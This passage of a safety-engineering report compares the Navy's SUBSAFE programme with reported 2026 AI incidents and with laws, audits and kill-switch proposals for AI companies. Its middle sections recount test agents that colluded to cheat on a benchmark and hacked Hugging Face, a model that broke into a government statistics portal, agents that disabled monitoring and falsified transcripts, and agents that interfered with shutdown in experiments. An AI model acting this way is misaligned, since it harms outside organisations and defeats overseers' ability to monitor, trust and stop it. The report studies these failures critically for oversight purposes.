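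Bourrier adds that the researchers never meant to give advice and never considered NASA an HRO. That answers critics who use the space shuttle to refute the theory, but it also limits the theory's usefulness. A company trying a new technology under commercial pressure is more like NASA than like an aircraft carrier, and the original research did not study such organisations.

### The loss of the Thresher

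On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people on board. The wreck lay more than 2,500 metres down, so investigators had to infer the cause. They thought a joint in a seawater pipe in the engine room had probably failed. Spray then disabled electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost the power to drive itself upwards. The crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air probably froze and blocked the pipes.

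Leveson describes the case in *Engineering a Safer World* and presents the Navy's response as a model safety programme. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 14% were below standard. If those joints were typical, more than 400 of the 3,000 were defective, but the Navy let the submarine sail without testing the rest. The investigators also criticised the specifications, the shipyard's work, the records and the operating procedures.

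### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy set up SUBSAFE less than two months later and issued its requirements that December. The programme aims to keep the sea out and to make sure that a submarine can recover if water gets in. It covers the hull and the systems whose failure could defeat either aim, and the Navy formally defines the boundary around them.

The Navy responded partly with better design. It replaced brazed joints in critical pipes with welded ones, enabled crews to shut seawater valves quickly from a distance, and fitted a more powerful emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks. The last two are active safeguards that people have to maintain, and most of SUBSAFE consists of making sure that these safeguards work.

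Certification covers the design, materials, construction and testing of everything inside the boundary. For each, the Navy requires objective quality evidence, meaning a statement of fact, based on observations, measurements or tests, that someone else can verify. For a valve, this might include a laboratory's strength test of the metal, a record linking that metal to the valve, and the result of a pressure test. Even an experienced engineer's assurance does not count. Neither does an estimate that failure is improbable, because nobody can check it. The Navy treats a part without the required evidence as uncertified, even if the work was perfect.

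This rule forbids the reasoning used to send Thresher to sea. Nobody had shown that the 2,855 untested joints were sound, and under SUBSAFE that alone would have been enough to keep the submarine in port.

The Navy also divides authority between three groups. A programme manager controls the money and the schedule. A separate technical authority decides which designs are acceptable, and the manager may choose only among those. An independent safety and quality office checks that everyone has complied. None of them can overrule the others to save time, whereas at OceanGate, Rush held all three powers.

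To keep a system certified, anyone who opens it for repair must follow a procedure that records what they removed and what they put back, and crews regularly inspect parts that wear. Everyone in the programme, from apprentices to admirals, attends yearly training that includes a film about Thresher.

### When audits work

The Navy runs two kinds of SUBSAFE audit. One examines the evidence for a single submarine before it goes to sea. The other examines whether the processes of a shipyard, contractor or office can produce work that the Navy could certify. The Navy also audits the headquarters that runs the programme, with field staff taking part.

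BP's audits at Texas City found the danger but changed little, because the managers who received them could carry on regardless. Under SUBSAFE, if an audit finds a gap in the evidence, the submarine does not sail until somebody closes it, so the people who can fix the fault bear the consequences of doing nothing. SUBSAFE auditors also ask questions with definite answers, such as whether a joint has a valid test record. An auditor who has to judge whether a refinery has a good safety culture is much easier to talk out of a finding.

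It helps that, as Dulac and colleagues point out, the Navy can keep a nuclear submarine in port for a long time in peacetime if safety requires it. By contrast, BP lost money whenever a unit stood idle, and airlines and chemical companies face the same pressure.

Even these audits mostly check records, which can be falsified. Between 1985 and 2017 the head of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for steel castings that shipyards used in Navy submarines. Federal prosecutors counted at least 240 affected batches. She told investigators she had thought one required test temperature, minus 100°F, was unreasonable. A colleague preparing to take over her job, not an audit, discovered the altered records. No hull is known to have failed as a result, but the Navy had to spend money checking the affected submarines. An auditor who had sent samples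 from randomly chosen castings to another laboratory would probably have caught the fraud much sooner.

### How strong the record is

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. The Navy had postponed the work Scorpion needed for SUBSAFE certification, and investigators never agreed on why it sank. No SUBSAFE-certified submarine has been lost at sea in more than 60 years. Counts of the earlier losses vary. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H Gram 075* gives at least 23 accidental losses over the Navy's whole history.

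This is much better evidence than the offshore oil industry has for safety cases. If the Navy had kept losing one submarine every three years, it would have lost about 21 since 1963, and the chance of losing none would have been negligible. But the early submarines were small and primitive, so this comparison overstates the programme's effect. It is fairer to start from the end of the Second World War. From 1945 to 1963 the Navy lost three submarines, one to a battery explosion and fire, one to a collision, and Thresher. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now, and the chance of losing none would still be only about 3 in 100,000.

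SUBSAFE mainly prevents flooding from failed parts, and the result is less impressive if only losses of that kind, like Thresher's, are counted. There was one in the 18 years before the programme. At that rate, three or four would have been expected since, and the chance of having none would be 3%. Even this overstates the evidence for SUBSAFE's effect, because the 18-year period ends with the accident that prompted the programme.

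Nuclear submarines also replaced diesel ones, whose large batteries could give off explosive gas. *H Gram 075* also reports that the frequency of accidental deaths across the Navy began to fall in the 1960s, so SUBSAFE was probably not the only improvement. The British navy, with a smaller fleet and its own rules, has lost no submarine at sea since 1951.

Still, the evidence includes an accident that a submarine survived, as well as the count of losses. In 2005 the San Francisco struck an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died and the bow was wrecked, but the pressure hull held and the crew brought the submarine to the surface. SUBSAFE is meant to prepare submarines for this kind of emergency, though one case cannot show how an uncertified vessel would have fared.

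A clean safety record can also weaken the programme that produced it. In the mid-1980s a Navy review found that people had become complacent after years of success and had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. The Navy had created the independent safety and quality office in 1985 to tighten compliance. Leveson warns in her later paper *Safety-III* that a long run without losses lowers people's perception of a risk but not the risk itself. The Navy noticed the problem at SUBSAFE because it was auditing compliance as well as counting accidents.

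### One hazard or all of them

SUBSAFE leaves out fire, weapons, the reactor and ordinary workplace injuries, which other programmes cover. The Navy keeps it narrow so that people do not spread their attention over everything that could go wrong. The American process-safety rule for chemical plants, by contrast, is management-based and covers all of a firm's major chemical hazards, so an inspector has far more to judge. The Nimrod safety case was also broad, and the fatal fire risk was one entry in a long list.

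A narrow safety programme leaves other hazards uncovered. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to the submarine Miami during maintenance in Maine. The Navy decided that repairs would be too expensive and scrapped it. SUBSAFE does not cover fire, so the programme had not failed, but the Navy lost a submarine that had passed its checks.

Narrow rules also work only when people know the hazard in advance. Engineers have understood for more than a century what sea pressure does to a hull, and the Navy could list the parts that matter. The Federal Aviation Administration could not have written a similar list for the 737 MAX without first learning what its new software could do. Leveson's criticism of HRO research therefore applies to SUBSAFE, a programme she admires, because it too protects a well-understood technology in an organisation that can accept delays. For an unfamiliar system, somebody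 has to search broadly for hazards before anyone can decide which few need checking this strict.

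## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

AI companies look for the dangers of an unfamiliar system partly by testing it, and in 2026 some of those tests caused damage. In the best-documented case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also acts through tools, such as by running code or using a network. A test environment is the computing setup, meant to be isolated, in which a company trains or evaluates a model.

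### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they cooperated to cheat on the test and attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the test was scored.

On 26 August, OpenAI summarised its own investigation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents that communicated with one another and about 700 that took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI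 did not intend to release.

The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says an alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and it admitted responsibility on 21 July. California, which is suing the company, alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

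The harm was limited. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently linked to ExploitGym or a similar test. The agents also obtained passwords and keys to some of Hugging Face's systems and compromised part of OpenAI's research network. The incident was more like one of the earlier vapour clouds at Texas City that drifted away than like the explosion there.

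### Stated causes and OpenAI's remedies

The two reports, taken together, name causes at every level:

| Where the cause lay | What the investigators reported | OpenAI's remedy | Type of remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of tasks | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Train agents to report a broken task and stop | Design change to the model |
| Isolation | The test environment relied on software with undiscovered flaws | Stronger barriers, so that one breach no longer gives access to the internet | Design change to the environment |
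| Training | Earlier training had rewarded similar cheating | Assess how an agent completed a task, as well as whether it did | Design change to the model |
| Instructions not followed | Agents went beyond the one weakness that each task allowed them to use | Train agents to stay within their permissions | Design change to the model |
| Monitoring | Automatic monitors were not running on these tests | Require monitors whenever strong models use tools in training or tests | Active safeguard, required by a rule |
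| Management | Staff saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related problem in July did not understand their significance | Rules on who must respond and who can stop or restart a run | Procedure |

OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses on its public models because it wanted to measure what the models it was testing could do. It did not blame a configuration error.

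The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of that difference is unsurprising, because an agent that solves its task has no reason to look for help. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the programs in ExploitGym cannot be exploited in the intended way.

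The inherently safer choice would be to remove the impossible tasks. OpenAI's remedy of training agents to stop leaves them in place. Testers have a reason to keep some of them, since a model that solves a task for the first time may be showing a new and dangerous ability, but they can get the same information from very hard tasks with a known solution.

OpenAI later tested the effect of the missing safeguards. When it added the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. Isolation would still have been necessary, because if the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have joined anyway.

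OpenAI says its current monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before acting, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had already improved the monitors using what it learned from the investigation.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 5 July its security team opened an incident because agents had overloaded a shared service. The team repaired the service, and OpenAI resumed the tests before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. Amoco and BP had similarly kept using the Texas City vent without investigating its earlier releases.

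Stronger isolation is the most dependable of the remedies because it protects outsiders regardless of why an agent attacks. But OpenAI had tested and validated the July environment, so any single barrier may have a flaw its builders missed.

### Later and earlier incidents

The new monitoring failed to stop another incident within weeks. On 20 September an agent got out of its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's summary of California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. OpenAI's August rule required staff to pause a run if they could not show within 30 minutes that a very severe alert was false. If the allegation is true, either nobody rated the alert as that severe or staff did not follow the rule. A petrol tank with an alarm but no automatic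 shut-off also depends on staff to act. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut a run down automatically.

Unlike the petrol in a tank, an AI agent may also be able to disable the system that monitors it. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

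An incident in June shows that the hacking test cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI had asked an experimental model in training about public spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model could not find the figures, it broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, according to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*. OpenAI says the model did not reach patient records. Nobody had asked it to attack anything, but like many of the July agents, it had a task it could not complete by permitted means.

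OpenAI also reported the Medicare breach late. It said it discovered the breach in August, but it emailed a general address at an Australian agency on 10 September, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The government then took several days to get the message to the national cyber security centre.

Two other companies, Anthropic and Meta, have said that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In Anthropic's case, the stated cause was a configuration error. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the company's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A checklist might catch such an error, but keeping test environments disconnected by default would depend less on staff remembering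 to check.

Nobody outside the companies knows how common these incidents are. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 of these cases when the state sued. The larger figure includes incidents that were not successful attacks. OpenAI is also the only company that has had to answer a state's questions, so the figure cannot show whether its record is worse than its competitors'.

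### The training pauses

In response to the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the newest models it planned to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the pause lasted two weeks and the large run went ahead on 28 August. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools, until stricter safeguards were ready.

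A pause removes the hazard completely, but only while it lasts, so any later benefit depends on what the company changes in the meantime. During its August pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, tested them by attacking them, and moved staff to safety work. These improvements did not prevent the September incident, though they may have prevented others.

The Navy's submarine programme also halts operations until a fault is fixed, but people outside the submarine's own project make that decision. OpenAI set the conditions for resuming its training and judged for itself when it had met them. A company in that position loses money and time against competitors with each week of delay, so it has a reason to set lenient conditions. OpenAI says it nevertheless accepted significant costs and delays to its research.

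### Who investigates AI accidents

The main inquiries into OpenAI's incidents differ greatly from an investigation by a statutory accident board such as the CSB or the NTSB:

| Inquiry | Independence | Access to evidence | Power to compel evidence | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Investigated itself, with outside advisers | All its own records | Not needed | Chose what to publish |
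| METR and Redwood researchers | Took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models | About 1,300 agent transcripts and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | None | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| California Attorney General | Independent of OpenAI | Whatever OpenAI supplies | Subpoenas, and now a lawsuit | Publishes its allegations |
| US accident boards | Independent of the firms they investigate | Sites, records and witnesses | Subpoenas | Publish their own findings and recommendations |

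OpenAI invited the METR and Redwood researchers for two days and later extended the invitation to six. It gave them more data when they asked, and they called the arrangement an excellent precedent. However, they could not question the research model behind most of the attack and had no direct access to OpenAI's systems.

The terms also left out the most important questions about causes, including how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked, and did not cover whether OpenAI's remedies would be effective. The only redaction the report describes concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. Most of the evidence about training, monitoring and management therefore comes from OpenAI alone, much as INSAG's 1986 account of Chernobyl came almost entirely from Soviet scientists. OpenAI has been more candid than they were, since it disclosed several of its own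 failures.

The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. This was a weakness because agents running on the same model had joined the attack. The researchers warned that the model's analysis probably contained errors they had not caught and could have been deliberately misleading. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. An accident board would face the same volume of evidence but could spend longer than six days on it. For example, the CSB published its final report on Texas City about two years after the explosion.

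California has stronger powers. It announced a formal investigation in August and served an investigative subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued on 16 November. The state says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, while OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. No court has tested the allegations.

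A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but it also gives the company a reason to admit as little as possible. Accident boards avoid part of this problem because they investigate to prevent repeat accidents and do not set penalties. A separate group of 15 states has demanded answers from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

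Australia has held two inquiries. In one, a parliamentary committee advised the government in October to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support compulsory incident reporting. The committee expected to publish its final report at the end of November.

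The second inquiry was a rapid review for the prime minister. In November the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*. The laws the government will consider include compulsory reporting of AI incidents. This would let investigators start earlier, but someone would still need the authority and expertise to examine a model's training.

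### Whether to blame the model or its surroundings

California and OpenAI emphasise different causes. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, by the California Attorney General's Office, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta attributes this to a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). OpenAI accepts that its safeguards were inadequate but gives more weight to the models' behaviour, which its spokesman described as a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Each side benefits from its own explanation, since the state has to show that OpenAI was at fault and the company looks less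 culpable if the whole industry has the problem.

There is evidence that both the models and their surroundings mattered. Some agents refused to join the attack while others in the same environment joined, so the surroundings did not determine everything. But refusals were rare, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack quickly joined in. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, which may mean that it was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, unless OpenAI simply launched far more agents with it. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that the surroundings mattered, since it came from changing them.

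The distinction is also less clear than it sounds, because OpenAI built both the environment and the model. An investigator who stops at "the model misbehaved" is applying Anna's stop rule to a model instead of a human operator, and leaves unexplained why the model misbehaved. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had then reinforced it. It says only that this "may have contributed" to the attack. If it did, the behaviour resulted partly from a design fault.

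METR has called for independent investigators to examine such questions, including whether specific training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's remedies would fix the root causes. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators could learn more by running the research model on solvable tasks and a different model on the original tasks, both in a much better sealed environment. For now, only OpenAI could arrange this because it has quarantined the research model.

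## Laws, audits and peer review for AI companies

Outsiders who wanted to know why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face had to rely mostly on what OpenAI agreed to show them. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois require frontier AI developers to disclose more about how they manage risk, and Illinois will also require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. None of these laws requires developers to build a particular safeguard into a model or test environment.

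### What the rules require

The laws apply to few companies. Those of the three American states cover models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Only a handful of models exceed that today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the states' threshold. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that this category concerns a model's capabilities, regardless of its intended use.

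President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026.

| Rule | Main duties or promises | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
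| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same as California | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Auditor and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
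| White House accord (2026) | Internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside assessment, a board committee | An outside auditor or evaluator | None |

Accounts differ on whether New York's law requires an audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. Mondaq describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first.

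All five are mainly management-based, so they leave the choice of controls to the company. The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally evades oversight. The company decides what to say about each. The Act's detailed requirements mostly concern documents. For example, the company must publish a summary of its audit within 30 days of receiving the report.

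The EU's duties work similarly. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice that the EU published in 2025. Developers that follow the code produce a safety framework and risk assessments, but make most technical choices themselves.

The accord's one promise about a result is that the companies will ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This resembles a general duty, which forbids the harm itself. But a general duty works through penalties or damages, and the accord has neither.

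Legislators had a good reason to choose management-based rules, because a regulator cannot list the dangers of a new AI model in advance. But these rules need inspectors who can judge a firm's plans. An analysis by the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The American penalties are small. Illinois applies its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that line, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of revenue. Late amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. OSHA fined BP $21 million after the Texas City refinery explosion. The state penalties may still matter to a company that cares about its reputation, but a company that expects to earn hundreds of millions from releasing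 a model on time would lose little by paying one.

### Incidents that the laws may not count

The July attack on Hugging Face might not have been reportable under the Illinois bill. Loss of control over a model, or theft of the model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Nobody was hurt in July, and the agents opened five customer datasets.

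One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, as long as the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that the July agents met this test, but the company would be the first to decide whether they did.

California's law has a similar gap, because late amendments also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked experts how to redefine critical incidents to include cases such as the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

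A definition of a reportable incident that requires harm excludes near misses, which are the most useful reports for a regulator trying to prevent a first disaster. It would have excluded the four vapour clouds at Texas City that drifted away without igniting.

### Liability as a rule about design

Courts may set design requirements that legislators avoided. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States, because a court deciding whether a company was negligent can ask what precautions were reasonable, even if few companies took them. In 1932, for example, a court found a tugboat at fault for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

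Anyone who sues OpenAI could make a similar argument, because the company had automatic monitors and did not run them on the July tests. A judge can decide whether running them would have cost little compared with the expected damage. The Illinois act gives private citizens no right to sue under it, but it leaves other law in place. Liability therefore covers all the precautions that the framework omits, but only after someone has been harmed and can show what caused the harm.

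### California's proposed shutdown power

A requirement that developers be able to shut down their models would be the closest American AI law has come to prescribing a design feature. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. His September 2026 order required only a study of the idea.

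The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. It recommends that developers should have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It separately recommends that state officials should be able to order a shutdown if the company refuses. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, the developer could challenge it in court, and the state would investigate afterwards and update its guidance.

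California has neither power yet. The recommendations need legislation, and lawmakers could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on shutdown authority and incident reporting.

The first recommendation is a performance-based rule, like requiring a test to show that the inflow to a petrol tank stops in time. Such a rule would have helped more in the 2026 incidents than the state's power to give orders. In July, the agents had stopped their activity inside Hugging Face six days before OpenAI traced it to them, so no switch would have helped without earlier detection. In September, an automatic cut-off could have ended the run as soon as OpenAI detected the escape, while state officials would have had trouble even learning of it in the two hours that the run allegedly continued. The power to give orders is for companies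 whose leaders refuse to stop, such as OceanGate, where nobody had that power over Stockton Rush.

Engineers would also have to decide what the switch turns off. An agent may run on several computers and work through other companies' services, so stopping one process may not stop the rest. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot switch off other people's copies.

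Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes two September papers. Oren Perez examined 1,213 AI incidents and judged that about 80% had no usable way to stop the system. In four out of five of those, somebody had the technical means to stop it but lacked the legal authority. This supports giving someone clear authority, although the 80% figure depends heavily on how Perez defined a usable stop. Amelie Knecht and colleagues tested 17 models and found that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control runs. This suggests that developers should put the switch where their agents cannot reach it, especially since OpenAI's agents have already disabled monitoring inside the company, but these controlled experiments do not show that agents would resist a real shutdown.

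### What an auditor could examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for AI audits. Outside experts would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against company policy, regulations and industry best practice. They would interview staff and see non-public information, such as a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company divides its computing power, and records of the company's decisions.

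The proposal covers the whole company because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. The July attack later showed this, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At Level 1, which they regard as the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At Level 2, auditors see more confidential material, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 2 audits soon for the leading developers. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4.

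That last limitation is serious because an auditor at Level 1 could miss falsified records, as the Navy's auditors did with the Tacoma foundry's steel tests.

Suppose an auditor had visited OpenAI in June 2026, a month before the attack. Some useful questions would have had definite answers:

- Do automatic monitors run whenever a strong model uses tools in a test? They did not run on the July tests.
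- Has any model ever solved each task in the test? For many of the tasks, the answer was no.
- Has someone tried to break out of the test environment? OpenAI had tested and validated it, so this answer would have been falsely reassuring.

An auditor of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose could have reported the missing monitors as a departure from good practice. Under the Illinois text, an auditor would mainly check whether the company had complied with the act, including by following its own framework. If the framework did not promise monitors during tests, the company could pass. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, so the report might mention the monitors, but the law would not require the company to switch them on, or to stop testing until it did. The Navy, by contrast, keeps a submarine in port until the evidence is complete.

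### Limits of AI audits

Few people are qualified to audit AI companies. Brundage and colleagues list expanding the auditing profession without lowering its quality among the most urgent problems. They propose an accreditation scheme and a body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees accountants who audit American public companies. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they would benefit from more auditing. Their claims about its benefits therefore need careful reading, but this interest does not weaken their admission that the best audits are not yet possible.

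California began to regulate AI auditors in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The November report recommends that the state also make independent testing compulsory at every stage from training to release.

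Auditors also depend on the companies that pay them. Illinois bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be agreeable. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the July attack, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. The November report suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies, which would remove the commercial part of the problem that Boeing's delegated employees faced.

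TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected to the Illinois bill because it would make private auditors reach highly subjective conclusions. The objection has some merit, because whether a developer has "substantially complied" with a loosely written framework is a matter of opinion, and the company can dispute an unfavourable answer. A rule can avoid this problem by having auditors answer questions with definite answers, as the submarine programme does. TechNet's objection is therefore a better argument for precise standards than against audits.

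Keeping audits current is difficult because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues think a finding could become misleading within days or weeks, and a yearly audit would miss most of the changes. Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS similarly went out of date before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, so that it lapses when a condition changes. Slow-changing matters such as management would get occasional deep reviews, major releases and serious incidents would trigger new ones, and software would monitor the parts that change daily.

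### The companies' own frameworks

Since the state laws enforce what a company writes in its framework, their effect depends largely on how demanding the framework is. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on the day that the Illinois House passed SB 315. According to Mondaq, OpenAI designed it to meet the requirements of all three states. OpenAI also endorsed the bill, perhaps because it wants strong rules or because it did not expect these to be much of a burden.

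A company can weaken its own safety commitments, as Anthropic did. Anthropic pledged in its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

One argument for the change is that if Anthropic stops and a less careful competitor continues, the world may be no safer and Anthropic has less influence over what happens next. But if every developer reasons this way, none will pause when the race is close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The old pledge was also voluntary and the company could withdraw it, so it was always worth less than it seemed.

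The Illinois text would not have prevented the change. A developer that modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the new version may be weaker. The law even gives a cautious company a reason to promise little, because it can be penalized for breaking its own framework but not for writing an undemanding one. The November report in California recommends addressing this with baseline state standards that every developer must meet.

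The accord leaves standards to the companies. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test, and the signatories will meet regularly to agree on best practices, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its requirement for an independent board committee is useful because a committee that receives the auditors' reports directly would at least know what they found. Before Texas City, no member of BP's board had the job of following up on safety audits.

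### Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry's peer reviews

David Victor, a professor of innovation and public policy at UC San Diego, has proposed in the Los Angeles Times that AI companies inspect one another, as American nuclear operators have done since the accident at Three Mile Island.

On 28 March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from a reactor. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They believed that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped. The accident involved a design fault in the light, an error by the operators and a failure to share information. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the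 Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The crew there worked out what was wrong, but nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

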